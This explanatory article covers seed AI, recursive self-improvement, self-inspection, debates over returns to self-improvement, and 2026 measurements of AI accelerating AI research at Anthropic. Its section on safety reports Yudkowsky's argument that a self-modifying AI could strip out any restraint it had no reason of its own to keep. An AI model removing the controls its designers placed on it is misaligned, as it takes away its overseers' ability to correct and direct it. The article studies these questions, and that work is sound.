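# Recursive self-modification and full self-inspection in seed AI designs

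## What a seed AI is and where the idea came from

A seed AI is a proposed kind of artificial mind that would grow more capable by rewriting its own program. The name and most of the early theory come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", and added that it has full access to its own source code.

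Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write and a computer carries out. Most programs never read their own. A program that sorts a company's incoming mail, for example, might send anything containing the word "invoice" to the accounts department until a programmer changes that rule. Suppose the program could open and edit the file that holds the rule. If the accounts department kept sending back newsletters that mention invoices, the program could look up the rule and tighten it. Looking up the rule is self-inspection, in which a system reads its own code and internal state. Tightening it is self-modification, in which a system changes the code or data that determine its own later behaviour.

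The mail sorter has these powers over only one file. It has no access to the part of the program that decides what counts as a mistake, or to the part that does the editing. A seed AI has access to all of its parts. Yudkowsky allowed for a wide range of ability, from an "infant" AI that can only alter bits of its code blindly to a mature one that can run any machine instruction and change any byte of memory it can see. The infant understands none of its code, and an AI could have access to its code for a long time before it understood much of it.

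The last term of the definition, recursive self-improvement, applies when a change makes the system better at finding further changes, which a tighter rule about invoices does not do.

### Goal systems

So far the mail sorter has a routine but no representation of what the routine is for. An AI's goal system is the part that represents what it wants and ranks actions by it. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a thermostat, which turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. It steers the room towards 73 without representing a room at 73. On his account, a mind does represent the world it desires, compares it with the world as it is, and picks the action that it predicts will lead from the current state to the desired one. Its actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its desires. For example, a mind that desires a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet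 will set the sponge on fire.

Within the goal system, Yudkowsky separated supergoals, which are wanted for themselves, from subgoals, which are wanted only because they lead to a supergoal. If the mail sorter had a goal system, its supergoal might be that every letter reaches somebody who can deal with it, and keeping newsletters out of the accounts folder would be a subgoal. Yudkowsky used numbers to show how a subgoal's value depends on what it leads to. Suppose that taking some action scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action then scores 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of the action's expected results loses value and the difference shrinks to 10.06, the event's score falls to 8.35. In the same way, if the company closed its accounts department, the subgoal of keeping the accounts folder clean would lose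 all its value without anybody having to delete it.

Subgoals are a shortcut, because a system with enough computing power could do without them and score every possible action directly by its expected effect on the supergoals. Yudkowsky thought that people who speculated about AI often mistakenly treated the two kinds of goal alike, for instance by assuming that supergoals must constantly shift and compete because subgoals do.

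The scheme is tidier than any known mind. Yudkowsky conceded that humans have no clear level at which supergoals sit, and he warned that his diagrams resembled an AI's thoughts only in the way a flowchart resembles a programmer's thoughts. The scheme is best read as a proposal for how to build a goal system. Whatever form the goal system takes, the important point is that a seed AI can edit it, because it is itself made of code and data.

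### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

The idea that a machine might improve machines is older than the term "seed AI". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces a version of it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that machines, once they could think, would soon surpass human powers. Muehlhauser also reports that the British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959. Later writers quote Good's (1965) statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

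Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of this sort would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

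Good's machine differs from a seed AI in two ways. First, it already surpasses people when his argument begins. Good expected that building it would require a better understanding of the human brain, so much of his paper concerns a theory of how brains store meaning and memories. Second, his machine designs other machines, and nothing in the argument requires it to read or rewrite itself. A seed AI begins well below human ability and works on its own code, so self-modification has to produce some of the progress that Good expected from neuroscience.

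Yudkowsky put these ideas together in a long document that he revised and renamed over several years, and its versions can be dated from his posts to a futurist mailing list. On 7 September 1998 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a temporary version that was 210 kilobytes long and about half finished. One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". He credited the philosopher Max More with provoking it by disputing that a human-level AI would lead to one with greater than human ability. The table of contents already has sections on seed AIs, on causality and goals, and on a "Prime Directive" that reads "No Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules of conduct built into the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

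In *Re: AI*, a reply dated 24 November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to develop nanotechnology. He was answering someone who had mocked the idea of a seed AI turning on humanity, and he agreed that this did not worry him. He wrote that the whole point was to attain greater-than-human intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) similarly assumed a seed AI that would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next.

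Version 2.0a followed on 18 May 2000, in a post headed *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the announcement that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He sent a notice to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which published it as *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*. The notice used "self-modifying" and "seed" as synonyms.

Safety became the larger part of the project during the next year. In September 2000 Yudkowsky took time off from the main document to write what he expected to be a small paper on "Friendly AI", his term for AI that benefits people and continues to do so however capable it becomes. In a later message to the list, he described trading comments on the subject with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who expected an AI's intelligence to grow slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that it would grow very rapidly, or at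 least that designers should prepare for that possibility. When he circulated the paper for comment on 18 April 2001, it was 740 kilobytes long, compared with 360 for everything else. In the announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) said that this was not the official launch. The Foresight Institute tentatively scheduled the launch for mid-June, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* came out on 15 June.

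*Creating Friendly AI* relies on a companion text of the same year, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for its theory of how an AI would work, and refers readers to it for a fuller account of the term "seed AI". It also quotes that text's statement of the project's ultimate purpose, which was to create a "Transition Guide", an entity that could develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through whatever came after.

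Yudkowsky gave two reasons for building a theory of safety around such an extreme machine. First, he thought the most likely course of events was a very rapid rise by a single self-improving AI. Second, he thought designers should make conservative assumptions. Someone estimating a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while someone designing the bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. Similarly, an AI designer should assume that the AI understands its own goal system and can change it in any way, because a design that stays safe under that assumption will probably stay safe with a weaker AI. This second reason holds even if the forecast is wrong, but it requires that the strong design be possible at all, and Yudkowsky admitted that sufficiently conservative assumptions can make the problem insoluble.

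*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the part of the theory about what a Friendly AI should be trying to do. Yudkowsky later asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point instead to a newer chapter on AI and global risk, which he called the new standard introduction.

### Evolution and a mind that helps to build itself

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a paper for a collection on general AI, contains the fullest early case for expecting much from self-modification. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 definition and argued for it by comparison with evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

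Yudkowsky wrote that "evolution never refactors its code". Refactoring a program means reorganising its structure to make later work easier, which usually involves changing many parts at once. Evolution cannot do this because it has no foresight, and a change spreads only if it helps straight away, given everything else already in place. Two changes that help together but do harm separately will almost never arrive together. Yudkowsky gives the example of an imaginary eye that needs five independent genes. If each gene occurs in a fifth of the population, one individual in 3,125 has all five, too few for the combination to offer any steady advantage. Evolution has to build such a feature in steps that are each useful when they appear.

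The genetic code is his example of a design that has become stuck. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter words, and the 64 possible words stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A designer could assign one of the spare words to a new amino acid to widen the range of possible proteins. But in any complex organism that word already occurs throughout the genome, and changing its meaning would wreck nearly everything that depends on it, unless millions of other changes replaced those occurrences at the same time. Human programmers routinely make coordinated changes of this kind.

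He concluded from this that deliberate thought evolved last in humans, on top of older systems that formed before there was any deliberation for them to support. Evolution has since had time to adjust those systems a little but not to rebuild them, and people can't rebuild them by hand either.

He then asked readers to imagine a mind "built in its own presence", starting as a complete working system made of crude parts. The system could use whatever intelligence it had, however slight, to improve those parts. *Creating Friendly AI* gives an example of where this might lead. If someone replaces a mature seed AI's fast method of sorting lists with a slow one, the AI will switch it back as soon as it notices. If someone deletes the fast method, and even the AI's memory of it, the AI will eventually invent it again, so the design no longer depends on anyone having put it there.

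The comparison shows that a designer with foresight can take routes that evolution can't, but not that an AI will be good enough at design to take them. Yudkowsky was fairly candid about this. He described a "chicken-and-egg limit", meaning that the weaker the AI, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. A young seed AI would have to begin with small components for which the programmers had supplied simple measures of success. At that stage, it might have little advantage over the programmers beyond not getting bored. He also denied that self-modification avoids the problem of creating intelligence, since it achieves nothing until there is some intelligence to apply. His nearest precedent was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of self-modifying rules of thumb, and he said that later AI projects had hardly reused its methods.

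Later summaries claim more for seed AI than the 2002 paper does. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong describes a seed AI that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own code "without human intervention". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists seed AI as one of several routes to general intelligence, alongside imitating the brain, and describes a system that learns to be intelligent on its own. In the 2002 paper, programmers are still involved at the start and must build the first functioning mind, which is "a heroic feat in itself".

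### Why the two powers mattered for safety

Yudkowsky expected an AI that could read and rewrite all of itself to be able to remove any restraint it had no reason of its own to keep, and concluded that "you cannot coerce a self-modifying AI". But he also saw a safety benefit in this access. He thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, including mistakes about what a Friendly AI ought to do, and an AI that could examine and change its own goals might find and correct them. He therefore distinguished between getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn what is Friendly, and getting it to want to learn, and he considered the last of these the problem peculiar to Friendly AI. If an AI lost the wish to be Friendly, he wrote, "you've already lost", but an AI that wanted to learn would use its access to repair its makers' mistakes.

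## What makes self-modification recursive

A program can rewrite itself repeatedly without getting better at anything. Some computer viruses, for example, alter their code to evade detection software, but their behaviour stays the same. Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes this as self-modification without improvement. Most self-improving programs do improve something, but their gains soon stop.

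Suppose the mail sorter counts how often each word appears in letters that the accounts department keeps, and sorts new mail by those counts. Its sorting will improve as it processes more letters. This is learning within fixed code, because new mail changes the counts and therefore the program's behaviour, but not the method of counting.

An optimising compiler translates source code into processor instructions and arranges them to run faster while computing the same thing. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can process its own source code. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and that after a few more passes it would gain nothing. Running faster does not give the compiler any new optimisations, so it stops improving once it has applied the ones it has to itself.

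Now suppose the mail sorter replaces the routine that searches its archive with a better one of its own design. This self-edit goes beyond anything a compiler does, but it doesn't improve the part of the program that looks for possible edits. Self-modification becomes recursive when an edit improves that part. For example, a sorter that looks for edits by examining one misfiled letter at a time might rewrite itself to compare a month's misfiled letters and look for a common cause. It could then find edits it would previously have missed, and one of those might further improve how it looks for edits.

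### Weak and strong self-improvement

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. Both have an improver and a body of content that it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself. His main example is human culture, which has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, although human brains have hardly changed since the process began. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that nothing known in nature worked this way, but that a seed AI would.

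Yudkowsky called the start of recursive self-modification "self-encapsulation". When a seed AI improves one of its components, it joins the programmers as a cause of that component. Any later improvement to the AI, whoever makes it, therefore improves one of the component's causes and may let the AI improve the component again. For example, an AI that has rewritten its own memory system and later becomes a better programmer can return to the memory system and improve it further. But this second round doesn't guarantee a third. If the AI has reworked only a few small parts of itself, Yudkowsky expected the extra gains to be small compared with what the programmers contribute.

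Strong self-improvement need not be fast, since the improver starts out very weak. Yudkowsky wrote that the history of human culture, which was driven by an already powerful intelligence, can't be used to set a minimum speed for the early stages or a maximum for the later ones.

He described a seed AI's progress using several scales of "epochs", including one for how well it understands its own code and another for its supply of possible improvements. An AI at the bottom of the second scale has a few rigid routines, applies them everywhere and runs out, as the compiler does. A more capable one searches through possible changes. Adding computing power sometimes turns up more of them, but the amount needed grows exponentially, and the AI can still conceive of only the same kinds of change. An AI that is competent at programming can always see plenty of possible improvements, and the programmers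 usually upgrade it before it has used them up. Even then, only the programmers' upgrades bring new kinds of improvement within reach. On this scale, recursive improvement begins when some of the AI's own changes also make new kinds of improvement possible.

Yudkowsky used a separate scale to describe how the work is divided between the programmers and the AI. At first, a programmer with the AI achieves no more than a programmer with an ordinary compiler. Later, the AI can improve the few components it understands, which is a sign of progress but does not noticeably speed up the project. Development is "strongly" programmer-dominated if the AI has taken over a significant share of the work but nearly all the progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. It is "weakly" programmer-dominated if both make the same kinds of improvement but the programmers are better at it or have more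 time. Yudkowsky ended the list there because AI researchers of the day treated anything further as taboo, but he then described the later stages, in which the AI draws level with the programmers and then overtakes them. At some point it may reach "open-ended" self-improvement, in which progress can continue without them.

His condition for open-ended improvement was that each level of ability must reveal enough opportunities for improvement to reach the next. He admitted that he had no idea at what level this begins to be true.

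### A worked example

Suppose that a system's first improvement to itself adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and that each improvement makes possible another one r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20, but never exceeds it. If r is 1, every round adds another 10 points. If r is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and the total passes 150 in the tenth round.

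| r | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 500.0 |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | 11,639.1 |

After three rounds, a system with an r of 0.9 looks much like one with an r of 1.1, although the first will never get past 100 points and the second has no limit. Even with perfect measurements, r would be hard to estimate from a short record of improvements.

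The example holds r constant, but the compiler's gains of 20 per cent, then 3 per cent, then nothing imply an r of 0.15 that falls to zero. It also ignores the programmers, who would supply most of the gains in the early epochs, and assumes that ability is a single quantity. Yampolskiy objects that a change usually brings a gain in one area and a loss in another, and asks how anyone would compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He also cites the philosopher David Chalmers's worry that the abilities people would like to amplify might be unrelated to the ability to design better software. A system could then keep earning points without getting better at improving itself.

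The example also doesn't specify how long a round takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, showed how much this can matter using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The counterpart of r in a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The rise was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

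An improvement to an AI that requires a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron, and one that the AI can make by rewriting its software is like a prompt neutron. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. Fermi could calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor, because he understood uranium, but nobody has a comparable understanding of what makes one thinking program better than another.

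### The dispute over returns

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes rival views of how large r is likely to be. The most pessimistic is based on the fact that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If self-improvement is one of them, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only about log(w). With logarithms to base two, 1,000 units of work yield about 10. Putting in all 1,010 units yields about 10 again, so the AI's extra ability barely increases its next gain.

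The economist Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky in the 2008 online AI-Foom debate, expected better returns than that but doubted that one system would collect them. According to Yudkowsky's summary of his position, which Hanson had not confirmed as fair, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as if r were slightly above 1. On this view, there is no reason to think that moving the thinking from brains to chips will change this. A single AI would also contribute very little compared with seven billion people, so AI would advance mainly through the work of the whole economy and very little through any one AI's work on itself. The change could still be drastic, since Hanson has predicted that the economy would come to double in size in between a month and a year.

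Yudkowsky replied that the economy's record comes from a weakly self-improving process. Agriculture, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but none of them allowed people to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He also argued that gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder to find during human evolution, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

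The evolutionary argument has some force against the pessimistic view but much less against Hanson, who could accept that intelligence is fairly easy to improve and still expect thousands of firms to share in improving it. Yudkowsky called his own version incredibly oversimplified, and what evolution required to improve intelligence is a doubtful guide to what an engineer would require, particularly given his argument that the two design in such different ways. The main disagreement is whether one system could improve itself faster than it could buy or copy improvements from everybody else. To make progress, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it.

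Yampolskiy lists reasons to expect a ceiling on self-improvement. Physics limits how much any computer can compute, although he accepts that we are far from that limit. Some problems, such as checkers, have perfect solutions that greater intelligence cannot improve on. A self-improving system also has to test whether its next version is more intelligent than itself, and nobody knows how to do that.

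He also reports Matt Mahoney's result that the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rewrites. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest complete description of something. If a program improves itself with no outside input, the original program and the number one million are enough to describe its millionth version. The number adds only about 20 binary digits, so in this sense the program has learned almost nothing. However, the result does not apply to an AI that reads books or runs experiments, and a short program can still be very capable if it has enough time to run.

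Yampolskiy's attempt to prove impossibility outright is weaker. He argues that a program that cannot solve a problem cannot rewrite itself into a program that can, because the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along. The same reasoning would imply that a student who learns algebra could do algebra before learning it. The argument treats what a system can do now as the same as what it could eventually become able to do, while the dispute over r is about how quickly a system gets from one to the other.

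### Improvement without a self-rewriting agent

So far we have considered programs that improve themselves, but feedback does not require the improver and the thing it improves to be the same program. Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement direct when a system makes all of its own modifications, and indirect when people and AI systems together build the next AI.

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes an alternative to the seed AI based on indirect recursion. Developing AI consists of tasks such as proposing designs, writing code, running tests and comparing results. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, better systems speed up the development of still better ones, and no agent has to rewrite itself. The systems that do this work can be specialised tools, separate from the products they help build. If Drexler is right, developers could get rapid recursive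 improvement without building a seed AI or giving any one system control of its own code.

Current practice is much closer to Drexler's picture. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude consists mostly of numbers that a training program has adjusted. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to improve the training program, the improved program produces a new model and leaves the existing model unchanged. Some experimental systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, do edit their own code, but the large gains in AI have not come from them.

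People nevertheless use "recursive self-improvement" for both. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that some writers use the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that the company is not there yet. A laboratory could therefore meet one of these definitions but not another.

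### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. It rates work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none of the work had reached AL5.

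The method calls for some caution. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product did the grading. The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of progress, because that quarter of the work may or may not be the part on which the next model depends.

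A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows AI's contributions more directly, at least for models from early 2026. The Decoder reports METR's finding that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 per cent each. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program, they made only small further gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) builds on the common remark that AI only picks the low-hanging fruit of research, comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. A new robot produces a burst of apples and then little more, unless the harvest somehow pays for a taller robot.

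### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback has to be. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. For the level of GPT-2, a language model of 2019, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 700. Greater efficiency affects further progress in two ways. It can make the next gain in efficiency easier or harder to find, and it also produces more capable models, which then help with the research. The authors call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The condition for this is

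a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage by which 1 per cent more efficiency directly speeds up further gains, c is the percentage by which it raises the models' capabilities, and b is the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability speeds up the research. If a were 0.4 and c were 0.5, for instance, b would have to be above 1.2. A sum below 1 does not impose a ceiling, as an r below 1 did in the points example, but progress slows in percentage terms. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a alone has been well below 1, so any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from the models' help.

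By the paper's rough estimate, AI does not yet help AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, but since the arrival of coding agents the figure has been about 9 per cent. The paper stresses that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising.

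Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 hours each and AI can speed up only one of them. However good the AI becomes, training will still take at least 50 hours. This pattern has been called a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that stops when the part AI cannot improve takes up most of the total time. Shortages of data, of computing power for experiments or of human judgement could have the same effect. AI could also get steadily better at optimising algorithms but little better at anything else.

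Newer evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

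The estimate is fragile. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

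Even if the doubled rate is accurate, it does not show that the loop sustains itself. Benchmark scores would bend upwards in the same way if AI tools had doubled the speed of research once and then stopped getting more useful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on r, and there is some sign that it might. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure of a few months earlier. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next year.

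But those are self-reports from informal polls, and they seem inconsistent with models that improve only twice as fast. Either the staff overestimate the help they get or something else is holding the research back. Human attention may be one limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. On Yudkowsky's 2002 scale, that is probably still strongly programmer-dominated development, with the AI doing a large share of the work and people supplying most of the ideas.

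## What access to one's own source code gives and does not give

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to find improvements by reading its own code. How much this helps depends on what it can do with the code. Suppose the mail sorter's source code has a line that skips any letter more than 40 days old. The sorter possesses that line if it can open the file and copy it. It can predict the line if it can work out, without running it, that a 42-day-old letter will stay in the tray. It understands the line if it knows what the line is for. For example, the line might be there because the accounts department closes its books every 40 days and can't act on anything older.

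Possession, prediction and understanding are three grades of access, and having one does not guarantee the next. A backup program can copy code without being able to predict what it will do. The sorter might predict what the line will do to every letter and still not know whether changing 40 to 60 would be an improvement, because the reason for the number has to do with the accounts department and isn't in the file. Understanding does not guarantee prediction either. A programmer can know what every part of a chess program is for and still need to run it to find out which move it will make.

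### Yudkowsky's scale of self-understanding

People have little access to their own workings. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that we can think thoughts about thoughts but not about individual neurons. We also can't watch ourselves form a memory, reinforce a skill or allocate our attention. He thought an artificial mind could have much better access to all of these. Yampolskiy lists such access among the advantages people expect AI systems to have over human programmers, along with "native sensory hardware for source code".

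Yudkowsky also proposed that an AI could have a "codic" modality, a sensory system that perceives structure in code, from a simplified teaching language down to the processor's own instructions. Human vision turns points of light into edges and objects before a person starts to think about them, but people have no similar sense for programs. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex, drawing one pixel at a time, and thought this was why software is so fragile. He thought an AI with a codic modality might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. The modality would probably help more with prediction than with understanding, because an AI could perceive a program's structure without learning why anyone wanted the program.

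Yudkowsky's scale for how well an AI understands its own code has four epochs, and the AI has physical access to its code in all of them. In the first, it can change the code only in ways that preserve the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does. Yudkowsky denied that this was real understanding.

In the second epoch, the AI can change an algorithm in ways that fit a simple idea of what the algorithm is for. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a data store in which the last item in is the first out. A programmer can build a stack from an array, which is a row of adjacent memory cells, or from a linked list, in which each item records where to find the next. An AI in the second epoch would know what the two have in common. He thought even this was beyond the AI of 2002, at least without help.

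An AI in the third epoch can connect particular algorithms to simple measures of how useful they are in thinking, such as how fast its memory supplies a concept and how much the concept helps. It could then invent and test a new memory algorithm, although Yudkowsky warned that its inventions might not be any good. In the fourth epoch, the AI needs a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system. It can trace every step from its idea of intelligence, through what it observes of its own thinking, to its source code and stored data.

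His account of how people design things contains a simpler line of this sort. Someone designing a bicycle starts from good transport, which requires fast propulsion, which requires something that pushes on the ground, which leads to a wheel and eventually to spokes and tyres. Anyone who can follow the line in both directions knows what a spoke is for and what would go wrong without it. In the fourth epoch, intelligence takes the place of good transport. An AI therefore needs a sound theory of intelligence to reach that epoch, and it won't find one in its code, just as someone who had never travelled could not learn what transport is by studying spokes closely. Yudkowsky accepted something like this when he wrote that a supposed AI without significant intelligence to begin with would remain in the first epoch permanently.

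### When a system may say "I"

A system can also learn about itself by observing what it does. Yudkowsky explored this with an imaginary AI called Aisa. He started from AI researcher Drew McDermott's criticism of programs whose parts have suggestive names. A program might have a symbol called "hamburger" but contain no other information about hamburgers, and it would run just as well if the programmers had called the symbol G0025. Yudkowsky asked what would make Aisa's symbol "Aisa" any different.

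Suppose Aisa can detect when it uses a heuristic, or rule of thumb. It notices that it tends to use heuristic X in certain situations and with certain results, so it begins to predict when it will use X and what will happen. It also notices that giving one of its processes more computing power produces useful thoughts of a certain kind, and it starts to do this deliberately. Aisa's model of itself now guides what it does to itself, and Yudkowsky thought this was enough to give the sentence "Aisa is using heuristic X" real meaning.

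Yudkowsky was less sure that Aisa could say "*I* am using heuristic X". He recalled a remark by Lenat, the author of Eurisko, that his later program Cyc knows there is a thing called Cyc but not that it *is* Cyc. Yudkowsky replied that if there is a real gap between the two sentences, modelling oneself must differ in some practical way from modelling a similar AI, and the AI can say "I" once its thinking shows that difference.

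Yudkowsky found one difference in planning between how an AI thinks about itself and how it thinks about a similar AI. Suppose an AI called Aisa has a goal that requires actions A, B and C in that order. A is useless unless B and C follow, so Aisa has a reason to do A only if it expects itself to do B and C. Aisa might also predict that a similar AI, Aileen, will use heuristic X, but it can only arrive at that belief by modelling Aileen. Aisa can decide whether to use heuristic X itself, so "I plan to use heuristic X" is a different sort of thought from "I predict that Aileen will use heuristic X". Yudkowsky did not offer this difference as a test of consciousness, or of legal or moral personhood.

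Aisa gets this far without reading any of its source code. Its model of itself is a rudimentary self-image, which is the description a system uses to plan changes to itself. *Creating Friendly AI* treated a system's self-image as interchangeable with its design. The example also suggests an answer to a question from Yampolskiy, who asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, if not the code, when a system replaces most of its code from one generation to the next. On Yudkowsky's account, it could be the connection between what the system decides now and what it does later, which might survive a complete change of code.

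### How a program can contain its own text

It may seem impossible for a program to contain its own complete text. The text would have to include the copy, the copy would have to include another copy, and so on without end. An instruction in English shows the way out:

*Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"*

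Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it in full. This works because the quoted part is a copy of only half the instruction, and the other half explains how to rebuild the whole from that copy. A program can reproduce itself the same way. Its first part stores the text of the second, and the second uses that text to reconstruct the first.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure f that accepts the text of a program and some further input. Then there is a program e such that, for every input y,

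e(y) = f(e, y)

Here e is a running program on the left and a piece of text that f can examine on the right. For example, if f counts the lines of the text and adds y, then e returns its own line count plus y. In practice a program can usually just open the file that holds its code. The theorem shows that self-reading is logically possible even without a file, but it guarantees only that the program can obtain its own code.

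Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that such results depend on something outside the description that stays fixed. He represents a system's self-modification by an operation U, its ability to tell things apart by D, and its self-description by R. The difference between applying U and R in one order and in the other is written [U, R]. If R is built out of D, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. So when a system modifies its ability to tell things apart, its self-description generally changes too, unless the terms cancel.

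When a seed AI uses a description of itself to plan an edit to its code, the edit can make that description out of date. This need not be serious, because the AI can read its new code and write a new description. It becomes serious if the edit damages the routine that reads the code, because the AI would then be using the damaged routine to check for the damage.

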